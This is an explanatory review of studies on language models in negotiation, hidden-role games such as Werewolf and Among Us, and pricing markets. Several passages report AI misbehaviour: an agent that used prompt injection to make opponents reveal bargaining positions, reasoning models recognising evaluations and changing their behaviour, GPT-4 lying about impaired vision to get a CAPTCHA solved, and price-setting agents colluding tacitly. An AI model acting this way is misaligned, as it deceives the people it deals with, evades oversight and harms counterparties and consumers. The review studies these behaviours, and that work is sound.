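Suppose they agree to state what each item is worth to them, give each item to whoever states the higher value, and then use a cash payment to even out their stated gains. If both are honest, each gets $80 and nobody pays anything.

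Ann can do better by saying that each item is worth $50 to her. She still gets the camera, because Ben values it at only $20. But her stated gain is now $50 and his is $80, so he pays her $15. She ends up with $95 and he with $65.

If Ben does the same, they both state $50 for each item. Their statements no longer show who should get what, so they toss a coin. Half the time each gets the item worth $80 to them, and half the time the one worth $20.

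| Who misstates their values | Ann gets | Ben gets | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | $80 | $80 | $160 |
| Only Ann | $95 | $65 | $160 |
| Both | $50 on average | $50 on average | $100 on average |
| No deal | $0 | $0 | $0 |

By reasoning carefully, Ann could discover that she and Ben want different things, which benefits both. She could also work out how to take another $15 from him, but if Ben reasons the same way about her, both lose.

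### Three outcomes to keep apart

A negotiator's results have at least three parts: how often it reaches a deal (agreement rate), how much the deal is worth to both sides together (joint value), and how much of that value it keeps (own share). An agent that closes 90% of possible deals and keeps 40% of the gains from each captures 36% of the available gains, the same as an agent that closes 60% and keeps 60%.

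*TERMS-Bench* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses this breakdown to score 13 language models. Each model negotiated prices 1,800 times with a simulated opponent whose limit, urgency and style were hidden from the model but known to the researchers. In some negotiations no price suited both sides, so agreeing was a mistake. The strongest models almost always reached a deal when one was possible, so agreement rate alone no longer distinguishes them, but they differed in how much of the gain they kept.

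### The same model with more and less thinking

Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, directly tested thinking budgets. A shop and its supplier negotiate how many units the shop will buy and what it will pay in total. Each unit costs the supplier 30 and sells in the shop for 60. The shop knows whether demand will average 80 units or 40, while the supplier knows only that the two are equally likely. They alternate offers for up to ten rounds, and delay reduces the value of a deal. For a player with a patience of 0.9, a profit agreed in round three counts for 81% of its face value.

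OpenAI's GPT-5.2 played both sides of 240 negotiations at each reasoning effort level, with both sides always set to the same level. The table gives joint value as a percentage of the most the two sides could have earned together.

| Effort | Deals reached | Rounds | Joint value before delay costs | Joint value after delay costs | Buyer's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 100% | 2.95 | 97.2% | 70.7% | 41.4% |
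| Medium | 100% | 2.68 | 98.2% | 76.9% | 37.9% |
| High | 100% | 2.53 | 97.7% | 78.5% | 36.5% |

More thinking produced faster deals and didn't cause impasse. Most of the speedup came between low and medium effort, and both sides benefited from the time saved. The contracts were hardly better, but at 97% of the maximum they had little room to improve. The differences in the buyer's share could be due to chance.

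These results can't show whether a negotiator who thinks harder gets a better deal against one who thinks less, because the two sides always thought equally hard. Testing that would require pairing a high-effort buyer with a low-effort seller, and a low-effort buyer with a high-effort seller.

Switching reasoning off altogether makes a bigger difference. In *The Price of Thought* (Hakimov, Bernard and colleagues, 2025), models played Deal or No Deal, a game much like Game Arena's Bargaining, against copies of themselves. After talking, both players secretly submit claims to the items, and both score zero if their combined claims exceed what is available. The table shows scores out of 100 for the English version.

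| Model | With reasoning | Without reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 | 94.4 | 90.1 |
| GPT-5 | 87.9 | 32.3 |
| GPT-5 mini | 75.7 | 23.7 |
| Qwen3 80B (two versions of the model) | 57.9 | 22.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B (reasoning version trained on DeepSeek-R1's output) | 24.3 | 43.5 |

Averaged over this game, two others and three languages, reasoning raised GPT-5's score from 61.1 to 92.5 at about four times the cost.

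The score combines how often the players finish a game within the rules with how efficient their deals are. In half of the games, the researchers told the players to maximise their joint total. In the other half, each player pursued its own score, but the researchers still graded the deal only on whether it wasted possible gains. The improvement therefore concerns joint value and rule-following, because the score doesn't measure how much each player gets for itself. Some of the improvement may come only from fewer formatting errors, as in chess, since one such error ends the game. In a sample game from Hakimov and colleagues, both players begin by truthfully describing what they value, like Ann and Ben in the first row of their table.

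Reasoning about the other side's hidden values also seems to help. *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (2026) reports that a standard agent performed substantially better when explicitly instructed to reason about its opponent in this way. In one of the paper's bargaining experiments, a buyer first guessed that a camera had cost the seller $300, then raised its guess to $350 when the seller came down by only $50.

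### Loss-making deals and misstated demand

Liang and Xu also compared nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba, each playing against itself. The weakest model from each company reached a deal in 96.8% of negotiations, and the strongest always did. Before delay costs, the weakest group achieved 91.0% of the maximum joint value and the strongest group achieved 98.9%.

The weakest models also accepted contracts that lost money for one side in 19.2% of negotiations, while the strongest never did. A loss-making contract is a mistake against any opponent, like a value mistake in poker, yet it counts as a success in the agreement rate. When both sides had a patience of 0.9, 54.0% of GPT-4o-mini's deals and 16.7% of Qwen2.5-14B's lost money for one side, compared with 1.7% of Gemini 2.5 Flash's. Of these three models, only Gemini 2.5 Flash can reason at length. Reasoning probably helps prevent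 such errors, although the models also differ in other ways.

A buyer whose shop expects high demand can gain by pretending to expect low demand. Another language model classified the messages and labeled 4.0% of high-demand buyers' turns as making this false claim. These buyers avoided the subject in nearly half of their turns. The strongest models imitated the other type of buyer, through offers as well as words, in 11.1% of turns, compared with 4.5% for the weakest.

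This evidence that more capable models misstate their values more is weak because nobody checked the labels by hand. The imitation also wasn't well calculated. In theory, impatient buyers should imitate more, but they imitated less.

### Warmth, dominance and written-out reasoning

*Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition led by MIT researchers in which 253 entrants wrote instructions for negotiating agents. All the agents ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small model without built-in lengthy reasoning. They held about 120,000 negotiations over the price of a chair, the terms of a tenancy and a job offer. GPT-4.5 rated how much each set of instructions emphasised warmth and dominance.

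Warm agents reached more deals. In the tenancy and job negotiations, which covered several issues, they also created more joint value and earned more for themselves, because they reached an impasse less often. In negotiations that ended in a deal, warm agents claimed less than others, and warmth had no significant effect on joint value. Dominant agents claimed more when they reached a deal but created less joint value, and they were no more likely to reach one.

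The entry with the best combined results told its agent to reason step by step before negotiating, working out its goals, what each item was worth, when to walk away and what the other side might want. It reached a deal in 81% of its negotiations and ranked in the 99th percentile for joint value and the 93rd for value claimed. This suggests that written reasoning can improve all three outcomes at once. But this was a single entry, its instructions also included defences against opponents who tried to extract its plan, and nobody ran the same instructions without the reasoning.

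Such defences were useful because the agent that claimed the most value used prompt injection. It placed commands in its messages that made other agents reveal their bargaining positions, so it didn't have to infer their hidden limits. Its opponents rated the experience in the bottom 4% of the competition.

### Bluffing with worthless money

*Cattle Trade* (Müller and Müller, 2026) tests language models on a card game that combines auctions, bargaining and bluffing. Four players collect sets of four matching animals. A player's score is the total value of her completed sets multiplied by the number of sets. Everyone knows what the animals are worth, but not how much money the others have.

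A player can challenge anyone who owns the same kind of animal by placing money cards face down. The opponent can take the money unseen and give up the animal, or make a hidden counteroffer, in which case the higher offer wins. Everyone starts with two cards worth zero, so an offer of three cards might be worth 150 or nothing. Someone wins the animal either way, so a challenge can't end in impasse, and the results measure only how well each player does for itself.

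Seven inexpensive language models and three simple programs played 242 games. Gemini 3 Flash came first in the main ranking, winning 72.9% of its games. TrackerAgent, a program that remembers every revealed card and estimates how much money the others have left, came second. The other six models ranked below it, although they had received the same information. The models made some basic errors. In one auction, DeepSeek v3.2 raised its bid from 10 to 850 over 49 rounds while nobody bid against it.

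Frequent bluffing did not in itself help or hurt an agent. Offers worth nothing made up 8.8% of Gemini 3 Flash's offers and 25.7% of those from Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which came last, but they also made up 27.0% of TrackerAgent's. Gemini 3 Flash timed these offers well, for instance by making them to opponents who had run out of money. Those offers were hardly bluffs, since the opponents couldn't make a higher counteroffer.

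All the models played at low reasoning effort, so the study doesn't show how more reasoning would affect their results. Of the two best models, Gemini 3 Flash wrote about 1,500 tokens per response and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite wrote about 80. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote the most and finished ninth of the ten players.

### What a signed deal is worth

*TradeWar* (Kong, Yang and Hou, 2026) examines what happens after the players agree. Six simulated countries negotiate tariffs and shares of one another's trade over five years. Each has hidden targets and a hidden minimum it will accept. Software rejects impossible terms, and exporters deliver only what they can produce. A country's score combines economic growth, unemployment, inflation, its trade balance and whether it obtained the supplies it needed.

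In each game, one type of agent ran three countries and another type ran the other three.

| Agent | Proposals accepted | Final score |
|---|---|---|
| Random choices | 15% | 38.4 |
| Fixed rules | 35% | 46.9 |
| Language model, step-by-step reasoning | 75% | 57.1 |
| The same, with memory of the current game | 80% | 60.2 |
| TACTIC | 85% | 68.8 |

TACTIC, the researchers' own agent, adds a profile of each opponent, a planning step and a review of how earlier deals turned out. All three language-model agents used GPT-4o-mini with the same instruction to reason step by step, so the table shows the effect of these additions but not of the reasoning.

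The five agents rank in the same order by agreement rate and by score, so Kong and colleagues' conclusion that agreement rate is a poor guide to a deal's value applies mainly to the size of the differences between agents. The step-by-step agent reached agreement more than twice as often as the fixed-rule agent and scored about 10 points higher, while TACTIC gained a further 12 points with only slightly more agreements.

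TACTIC's score rose from 58.2 to 73.2 over 20 consecutive games. A version that kept no memory between games reached only 65.2, so learning from the results of earlier deals evidently helped. But the researchers designed TACTIC for this game, and it may do less well in others. They also report each agent's own score, which leaves unclear how much of TACTIC's gain came at its opponents' expense.

### Claude agents in a real marketplace

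In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), 69 of the company's employees let Claude agents buy and sell belongings for them. Claude first interviewed each employee about what they wanted to trade and at what price. The agents then negotiated on Slack without consulting anyone. In the version whose deals the employees carried out, the agents made 186 trades worth just over $4,000.

Anthropic ran four versions of the market at once. Two used only Claude Opus 4.5, its strongest model at the time. In the other two, each employee had an even chance of getting Opus or the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5.

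People with Opus completed about two more deals than people with Haiku, a large difference when the average was between five and six. Opus also got better prices for the same item, earning $2.68 more than Haiku as a seller and paying $2.45 less as a buyer, when the median price was only $12. In one case, Haiku sold a broken folding bicycle for $38 and Opus sold it to the same buyer for $65.

The better prices only increased the agents' own share, since every extra dollar for the seller comes from the buyer. The extra deals may have added joint value, or Opus agents may have made deals that Haiku agents would otherwise have made. Opus and Haiku are different models, so reasoning may explain only part of the gap. Telling an agent to bargain aggressively had no statistically significant effect on prices or sales.

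The employees mostly didn't notice the difference. They rated Opus's deals 4.05 and Haiku's 4.06 on a scale where 4 means fair to both sides. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 preferred their Haiku results, which is compatible with chance. With so few people, the survey could easily have missed a modest preference. Still, the employees could compare their results from all four markets side by side, which a customer with a single agent couldn't do.

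### Would the results hold in real deals?

The case that benchmark skill carries over is strongest for routine purchasing. According to Liang and Xu, Walmart already uses negotiating agents from the company Pactum for small contracts with thousands of suppliers. Like the benchmarks, these negotiations have a clear goal and consist of messages about price and quantity. In Project Deal, the stronger model also did better with real goods. When Vaccaro and colleagues had people negotiate with the competition's agents, the people's ratings of the experience correlated at 0.54 with ratings from other agents.

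One objection to benchmarks is that they give each agent the exact value of everything. Good bargaining doesn't help an agent that is wrong about what its owner wants. In Project Deal, Claude had to learn this from an interview of less than ten minutes, and one agent bought its owner the same snowboard he already had.

Most benchmarks also leave out reputation. The agent that extracted its opponents' secrets did so in one-off negotiations, so its opponents had no later chance to refuse to deal with it. Warmth might help more, and prompt injection less, when companies trade with each other every month.

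Results from negotiations between copies of one model can be misleading too. When Liang and Xu raised the retail price to 120, GPT-4o-mini earned an expected $2,782 as a buyer and GPT-5.2 earned $2,059. They infer that a more capable buyer doesn't necessarily earn more. But GPT-4o-mini was buying from a copy of itself, so its higher earnings may reflect a weak seller. At the original price, replacing a GPT-5.2 buyer with the weaker GPT-5 mini, while keeping GPT-5.2 as the seller, reduced the buyer's share from 37.9% to 35.2%.

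Alibaba's Qwen3-Max is a more extreme case. When it plays against itself, the buyer takes 91.4% of the gains. But it keeps only 27% when it sells to other companies' models, which means much of the buyer's advantage in self-play comes from how easily Qwen3-Max gives way as a seller. Zhang and colleagues avoid this problem by giving every model the same simulated opponent. However, that opponent follows a fixed program, while a real one could study an agent's habits and adapt.

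## Werewolf and other hidden-role games: lying and catching lies

In the party game Werewolf, two players are secretly werewolves and the rest are villagers. Each night, the werewolves kill someone. Each day, the survivors talk and then vote to exile one player, whose role everyone learns. The villagers win by exiling both werewolves, and the werewolves win once they make up half of the survivors. One villager, the Seer, learns another player's role every night. Another, the Doctor, can protect someone from the werewolves.

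Deception is useful in poker and bargaining, but Werewolf depends mostly on it. The werewolves know each other, while the villagers start with no information about anyone. A werewolf has to hide its role to survive, and the villagers have to find the liars from what people say and how they vote.

### Bluffs, lies and deception

A werewolf who says "I am a villager" is lying, whereas a poker player who bluffs is making a move within the agreed rules and asserts nothing about the cards. Bluffing doesn't require an aim to deceive. In the one-bet game, regret matching uses only the winnings to learn how often to bluff, and the program doesn't represent the caller's beliefs. Those beliefs needn't be false either. In equilibrium, a third of bets are bluffs, and a caller who thinks so is right.

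A lie can fail to deceive. If all eight players in a game with two werewolves say "I am a villager", the words carry no information. A villager who ignores them is right to give each of the other seven players a 2 in 7 chance of being a werewolf.

*Among Us* (Golechha and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) defines lying as intentionally saying something factually incorrect, and deception as a statement or action, true or false, that aims to mislead others and gain an advantage. A werewolf who steers the discussion towards a villager's odd vote is deceiving the others without lying.

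The same false statement can come from a mistake, a habit or a plan, so the statement alone doesn't establish intent. In *From Hallucination to Scheming*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) call deception strategic only if there is evidence that the system pursues an objective, represents that misleading someone would advance it, and chooses its output for that reason. Researchers can look for such evidence by changing the incentive to deceive, reading the model's written reasoning, comparing its stated intentions with its later actions, or examining its internal activations.

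*When AI Deceives, It Looks Nothing Like Human Deception* (Yui and He, 2026) describes a game with evidence of this kind. When the villagers had cornered the last werewolf, played by Google's Gemini 3 Pro, it claimed to be the Doctor and recited an invented list of the players it had saved. The real Doctor protested. Gemini 3 Pro wrote in its private reasoning that a player called Quinn believed its claim and that it needed "to solidify Quinn's support". Quinn sided with it, and the werewolves won. The reasoning includes both Quinn's false belief and its use, which is much more than the record of a poker bluff shows. This evidence isn't conclusive, because a model's written reasoning doesn't always reflect how it reached its answer.

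### Scoring deceivers and detectors

An overall win rate mixes skill at deceiving with skill at detecting deception, so researchers usually rate each model separately in the two roles. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso do this in a text version of the video game Among Us, with five crewmates and two impostors. The crewmates walk around a map completing tasks, while the impostors pretend to do tasks and kill crewmates. When someone reports a body or calls an emergency meeting, the players discuss what happened and vote on whom to eject.

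Every model starts with an Elo rating of 1,500 as an impostor and another of 1,500 as a crewmate. Suppose an impostor rated 1,500 faces crewmates whose average rating is 1,700. Its expected score is

1 ÷ (1 + 10^(200/400)) = 0.24.

If it wins, its rating as an impostor rises by 32 × (1 − 0.24), or about 24 points. If it loses, the rating falls by 32 × 0.24, or about 8.

Golechha and Garriga-Alonso call these ratings "Deception Elo" and "Detection Elo", but both measure winning. Impostors also win if the game reaches 50 steps, and crewmates can win by finishing their tasks without identifying an impostor. A model could earn a high rating as an impostor by killing efficiently and saying little.

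Votes are an imperfect measure of detection too. In *Game Arena*, Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues (2026) tracked how accurately models identified hidden roles in Werewolf, and every model scored about 0.65. They attribute the similar scores to capable models settling on a common target during the discussion. A model that has worked out who the werewolf is may also vote for someone else to keep its own role hidden.

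### Eight models in 31,472 games of Werewolf

Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues first had to stop the villagers from winning too easily. With Gemini 3 Pro playing all eight seats under standard rules, the villagers won 73.4% of 500 games. Their strategy was simple, with the Seer announcing his role at once and the Doctor protecting him every night. The researchers barred the Doctor from protecting himself, or the same player two nights in a row. They also made tied votes harmless and rotated the order of speaking and voting. Under these rules, the villagers won 56.7% of games.

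Eight models then played 31,472 games. Villagers and werewolves have different chances of winning no matter who plays them, so the ratings compare models role by role. They give more weight to the roles and opponents that best separate strong models from weak ones. A rating of 0 is break-even. The last two columns show how the same eight models ranked in the researchers' chess and poker matches.

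| Model | Werewolf rating | Chess rank | Poker rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | +0.10% | 1 | 6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | −0.36% | 2 | 5 |
| GPT-5.2 | −1.12% | 3 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | −1.31% | 7 | 3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −3.67% | 8 | 4 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | −5.23% | 5 | 7 |
| Grok 4 | −5.28% | 4 | 2 |
| GPT-5 mini | −6.78% | 6 | 8 |

The models' Werewolf ranks correlate at 0.62 with their chess ranks and 0.21 with their poker ranks, but with only eight models, both figures could be due to chance. Still, the top three models in Werewolf are also the top three in chess, in the same order, so there is no sign that chess strength fails to carry over to Werewolf. Gemini 3 Pro did badly only in poker, where it folded its big blind to 43.8% of opening raises, the highest rate of any model. The ten-game suite in *Schedule, Rank, Profile* leaves out Werewolf, so the comparison doesn't cover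 the models that now lead in chess.

The two Gemini models were the best deceivers as werewolves in these games, and they also did well as villagers. GPT-5 mini did badly in every role. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4.1 Fast were weak as the Seer, who has to share secret knowledge without arousing suspicion.

Yui and He calculated win rates as a werewolf from the same collection of games. Gemini 3 Pro won 44.6%, Grok 4 won 22.1% and GPT-5 mini won 13.6%. An AI agent did the analysis for a blog post, so these figures need some caution. A model's win rate also depends partly on its werewolf partner. Two Gemini 3 Pro werewolves together won 52.1% of their games, while pairs of different models averaged 31.7%. In the test of the rules, where the villagers were also copies of Gemini 3 Pro, the werewolves won only 43.3%. Gemini 3 Pro therefore seems both better at fooling others and harder to fool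 than the average model.

None of this isolates reasoning, because no model played at more than one thinking budget.

### Does reasoning help the liar more?

The claim that reasoning improves deception more than detection comes largely from Golechha and Garriga-Alonso. In 2025, they had 18 models play 2,054 games of Among Us. Reasoning models such as DeepSeek R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet were rated much higher as impostors than the others. As crewmates, smaller models and models without reasoning did about as well as the frontier models. The researchers concluded that frontier progress improves deception more than detection.

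Team size could explain part of that difference. Each game has two impostors and five crewmates, with models assigned to seats at random. Even if reasoning improved both skills equally, a model's rating as a crewmate would probably move less, because its four teammates dilute its influence. The reasoning models were also often newer and larger than the others. Under the rules, an impostor can also win without deceiving anyone.

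Mirakhor (2026), in *Towards Socially Intelligent Multi-Agent Systems*, examined that last problem. He ran more than 8,700 games of Among Us with 21 models and asked the players at fixed points in each meeting what they believed about one another. He used their answers to measure deception and detection independently of who won.

A model's rating as a crewmate correlated at 0.81 with its measured skill at detection. Its rating as an impostor correlated at only 0.22 with measured deception and 0.47 with survival. All 21 models had negative deception scores when they played against copies of themselves. A model can therefore win often as an impostor without deceiving successfully.

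Mirakhor also found the opposite trend from the 2025 study. Among open models, detection improved with size and deception did not. Among closed models, the stronger group was better at detection but about equal at deception. Size isn't the same as reasoning, though. The models trained on DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning changed their suspicions more than any other open family, which suggests that reasoning can sharpen judgments without making them more stable.

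Varying one model's thinking budget is a better test of reasoning. In *Trust, Lies, and Long Memories*, Ellawela (2026) did this with GPT-5.1 in Avalon, another hidden-role game. Three good players and two evil ones choose teams for a series of missions, and an evil player on a team can secretly sabotage the mission. Patient evil players let early missions succeed to gain trust, then sabotage later ones.

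| Reasoning effort | Thinking time per decision | Games with this tactic |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 7.5 seconds | 0 of 6 |
| Medium | 37.5 seconds | 5 of 6 |
| High | 107 seconds | 4 of 6 |

Zero out of six understates how often the tactic appeared at low effort. It appeared in 27 of 76 other five-player games at that setting, or 36%. If that is the normal rate, there is a less than 1% chance that it would appear in nine of the 12 games at medium or high effort. But the agents remembered earlier games, so one successful example could have influenced several later ones. Raising the effort beyond medium also doesn't seem to have helped.

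In Avalon, evil players also have to detect a hidden role. One good player, Merlin, knows who is evil and has to hide that knowledge. If the good team completes its missions, the evil team can still win by naming Merlin. The guess was right 67% of the time at low effort, 75% at medium and 100% at high, but on only three or four attempts each. More thinking may help players both to gain trust through deception and to identify someone who is hiding a role. Every player in a game had the same thinking budget, so the experiment can't show which side would gain more from extra thinking.

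Telling a model to reason is less effective than letting a model trained to reason do so for longer. Bauer (2026), in *Evaluating Large Language Models in a Complex Hidden Role Game*, tested models in Secret Hitler, where a secret minority of fascists tries to pass its policies and protect its leader. Neither step-by-step prompting nor memory improved results, and win rates in fascist roles were up to 23.2% worse. The models often gave themselves away, and their games were about 40% shorter than games between humans. Llama 3.1 70B, one of the models tested, matched expert players' votes 59.7% of the time, compared with 86.7% for simple rule-based programs. Llama was not trained to reason at length, so the result is weak evidence about current reasoning models.

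Other comparisons show that stronger models tend to be better deceivers, but not why. *Hoodwinked* (O'Gara, 2023) tested GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in a murder game. The more advanced model was the more effective killer in 18 of 24 comparisons, apparently because it argued more persuasively in discussions. In 2025, the French startup Foaster ran 210 games of Werewolf with seven models, and GPT-5 came first, according to The Decoder. Foaster's *Round-robin results, role-conditioned Elo, and early behavior signals* rates each model separately as a werewolf and as a villager, but a comparison of seven models can't separate the effect of reasoning from their other differences.

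There is reasonable evidence that more capable models are better at some forms of deception, and that thinking longer makes their deception more patient. The evidence that detection lags behind deception is much weaker. It rests mainly on ratings that team size could distort, and Mirakhor's more direct measures suggest the opposite.

### How much of the deception is lying?

Impostors in Among Us seem to avoid outright lies. Milkowski (2026), in *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems*, analysed 1,100 games and found that impostors mostly equivocated. They did so more under social pressure, but equivocating rarely raised their win rates. Yui and He likewise found that models whose hedging increased most when they played werewolves tended to win less often in that role, but the correlation (−0.64) is based on eight models and could be due to chance.

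The effect of pressure may depend on the game. *Triadic Werewolf* (2026), which adds a third faction, found that players did not tend to deceive more as a game went on. How much they deceived depended on the role and the model.

Counting lies is difficult because a deceptive role and a false statement are easy to confuse. In *WOLF* (2025), werewolves won 70 of 100 games, villagers won 10, and 20 had no winner. Players labelled 69.4% of their own statements as deceptive, but these included statements by villagers who had only been cautious or left something out. Other players often treated that caution as a sign of guilt. The statement counts are also inconsistent, since an average of 32.4 per game would give 3,240 over 100 games, but the paper reports 324.

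*Telling FIBS* (2026) labels 6,464 statements from Among Us by the speaker's role and, separately, by whether the speaker asserted something it knew to be false. Crewmates lied so rarely that the researchers had to instruct models to produce all 1,616 of the crewmates' false statements. Without those examples, a lie detector could score well by learning only to recognise impostors.

The dataset excludes statements that mislead without asserting anything false, a common gap in deception benchmarks. Shi and colleagues reviewed 50 of these benchmarks and found that all of them test fabrication (producing false content), but only nine test omission (withholding something relevant) and only three, including *WOLF*, touch on pragmatic distortion (misleading people with technically true statements). If impostors prefer to equivocate, most benchmarks don't test their main method of deception.

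Players can also deceive without speaking, for example when an impostor stands at a console and pretends to work. *Lies We Can See* (2026) moves Among Us into the 3D world of Minecraft, where models see the game as images, so that researchers can study deception through movement and action as well as speech.

### Reasoning and honesty outside games

Whether more reasoning makes a model more honest may depend on why it misleads people. Shi and colleagues use the term "behavioural deception" for misleading output that arises as a side effect of training, such as an invented citation or agreement with a user's mistake. A model that checks its answer before giving it might catch some of these errors. On TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions, frontier models have improved substantially, though they still do worse than people. But newer models differ from older ones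 in many ways, so this is only weak evidence that reasoning helps. In the poker study by Dai and colleagues, a reasoning model was slightly less factually accurate than one that didn't reason at length.

The evidence on strategic deception is more worrying. Shi and colleagues cite Fan and colleagues (2025), who found that reasoning models were 16% more likely than other models to recognise that they were being evaluated. Larger models were also more likely to change their behaviour when they noticed. A model that can recognise a test could behave well only when it expects someone to check, so a high honesty score on a test would be less reassuring for a reasoning model.

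Models can deceive strategically without long reasoning. GPT-4, which predates today's reasoning models, falsely claimed to have impaired vision to get a person to solve a CAPTCHA for it. Written reasoning can help people catch a deceptive model, since some models have spelled out their plans to deceive there. In other cases, the reasoning looked innocent and hid the model's real aim.

These findings concern different kinds of honesty and compare different models rather than the same model thinking for longer. A much better test would be to ask one model the same questions at several thinking budgets, with and without a reason to lie.

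### Does lying in a game predict lying elsewhere?

The rules of Werewolf require the werewolves to deceive, and everyone at the table knows it, so playing the role well doesn't make someone more likely to cheat a customer. Yui and He acknowledge that this limits their findings, because the game rewards deception. In the games that Golechha and Garriga-Alonso studied closely, models almost never lied as crewmates, though the same models lied as impostors. This also suggests that we can learn little from a game about how a model behaves when nobody has assigned it a deceptive role.

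The usual reply is that a game measures what a model can do, regardless of what it would choose to do elsewhere. Google DeepMind's Oran Kelly makes this case in *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* (2026), describing Werewolf as a way to test a model's capacity for deception without real-world stakes. A model that can keep up a false story through several days of questioning in Werewolf could use that ability for other purposes.

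This reply works better for successes than for failures. A model that plays a werewolf badly may be unable to deceive, or its honesty training may be holding it back. The impostors' preference for vague answers over outright lies fits either explanation. So a weak result in a game doesn't show that a model would be harmless with a different prompt or further training.

Some evidence also suggests that deception looks similar inside a model across settings. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activations, on ordinary questions the model answered after being told to pretend to be honest or dishonest. When they applied the probe to Among Us without retraining it, it rated a random deceptive example as more deceptive than a random honest one more than 95% of the time.

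The probe may be detecting pretence instead of an intention to mislead, because the model was playing a part in both settings. Its success in Among Us also doesn't show that it would detect a lie the model wasn't asked to tell. Testing it on models that deceive users without being asked to would address the objection more directly, but researchers would first need reliable examples of such lies.

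## What the results predict for AI agents that deal with one another

An AI agent that buys supplies or sets prices for a company is playing a game with hidden information, often against other AI agents. Research on games suggests four predictions about these dealings. Better-equipped agents will gain at the expense of weaker ones. Agents with fixed habits will lose to opponents who learn those habits. Agents that reason alike will collude or fail together. Agents that reason more will cooperate less when they can gain by free-riding.

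*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan et al., 2025), a report for the Cooperative AI Foundation, distinguishes three kinds of failure. In miscoordination, agents fail to cooperate even though they share a goal, as when two Diplomacy allies give orders that don't match. In conflict, agents with different goals fail to cooperate, as when Ann and Ben both misstate their values and lose $60 between them. In collusion, agents cooperate when nobody else wants them to, as when competing shops keep their prices high. Making every agent loyal to its owner would not prevent conflict, because the owners' interests differ.

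### Stronger agents and weaker counterparties

There is fairly good evidence that stronger agents get better prices. Claude Opus did better than Claude Haiku at trading real belongings in Anthropic's Project Deal. *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025) simulated consumer purchases in which agents bargained for both sides, and larger models got bigger discounts as buyers and higher profits as sellers. The seller's model mattered more than the buyer's. With GPT-3.5 as the buyer, the discounts different sellers gave varied by up to 14.9%.

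When a stronger agent gets a better price, the other agent loses by it, but the stronger agent can also gain by finding useful trade-offs or agreeing sooner, which need not hurt the weaker agent. Liang and Xu conclude that capability promotes balanced deals, though most of their evidence comes from models that bargained with copies of themselves.

A company could test the prediction by replacing a weak agent with a strong one while keeping the goods and the counterparty the same. If the counterparty earned as much as before, the strong agent's extra profit would not have come at the counterparty's expense.

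### Habits that others can learn

The strongest models in the GENSTRAT card games rarely varied their answers. This hurt their results little, but models earned more when given an opponent's strategy in advance. Shadarevian and colleagues did not test whether a model could work out that strategy over repeated play. In commerce, an agent could try to do so by practising against its own copy of the model a competitor uses.

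Pricing is one example of a costly habit. Lee (2026), in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, ran markets in which four AI sellers set prices simultaneously for 200 rounds. They could see one another's past prices but not communicate. If all four charge 2.05, the price a monopolist would choose, each earns 0.20 a round. A seller that drops to 1.50 earns 0.34 and leaves the others with 0.08 each. Sellers normally avoid doing this because they expect the others to cut their prices too.

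Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite opened with the highest prices of the four models. Once a market had settled, Gemini lowered its price in response to only about one in five new undercuts. The Claude and DeepSeek sellers charged a few cents less than Gemini and earned more. Their lower prices may not have been a response to Gemini's habit, since a seller that tends to charge slightly less would benefit in the same way.

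Being predictable can also be an advantage. A seller who always matches price cuts gives her rivals little reason to cut, because they can predict her response. Predictable habits are harmful when an opponent can profit from them. A test for such habits could compare two equally strong opponents, only one of which has practised against a copy of the agent. If practice brought no extra profit, the agent's predictability would not be a weakness, at least against opponents of that strength.

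### High prices without an agreement

In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had two GPT-4 agents set prices for competing firms over 300 rounds. Each agent saw both firms' recent prices and its own sales and profits. It could write plans for itself to use in the next round, but could not communicate with the other agent. The agents were told to maximise long-run profit, with no mention of collusion. The competitive benchmark is 1.47, the equilibrium price in a single round. A monopolist who owned both firms would charge 1.92.

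The researchers ran the experiment 21 times with each of two sets of instructions. The first warned the agents not to undermine profitability, and the second noted that pricing below the competitor usually sells more. Prices were above the competitive level with both sets, but higher with the first. In February 2026, the researchers repeated the experiment with the first set, using GPT-5.2 at high reasoning effort. The average price was 1.79, and the firms made about 43% of the extra profit that a monopolist would have made.

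The agents set high prices partly to avoid a price war. Fish and colleagues returned to earlier points in the recorded runs, replaced an agent's plan with a sentence about avoiding price wars, and had it choose a price again. The agent chose a substantially higher price. When they inserted sentences about undercutting instead, it chose a lower one. This is stronger evidence than the agents' written reasoning alone, because it shows that changing the plan changed the price.

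None of this shows that longer reasoning causes collusion. Lee kept reasoning to a minimum, and markets of four Claude Haiku 4.5 sellers still captured 79% of the extra profit available from monopoly pricing. Gemini markets captured 72% and DeepSeek markets 24%. GPT-5 nano markets captured none, because their prices drifted above the monopoly level.

In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether similar agents collude more by varying the differences between sellers. The sellers were agents based on the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. "Patient" agents were instructed to value future profits, while "short-sighted" ones cared mainly about the present.

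| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| A larger and a smaller model, both patient | 21% |
| One patient and one short-sighted agent | 10% |
| Two agents, one with less market data | 7% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |

Differences in patience and data weakened collusion, but a difference in model size did not. The larger model set a high price and the smaller one followed. Adding sellers eventually brought prices close to the competitive level, though Lee's four Claude sellers show that a market with four firms isn't necessarily safe from collusion.

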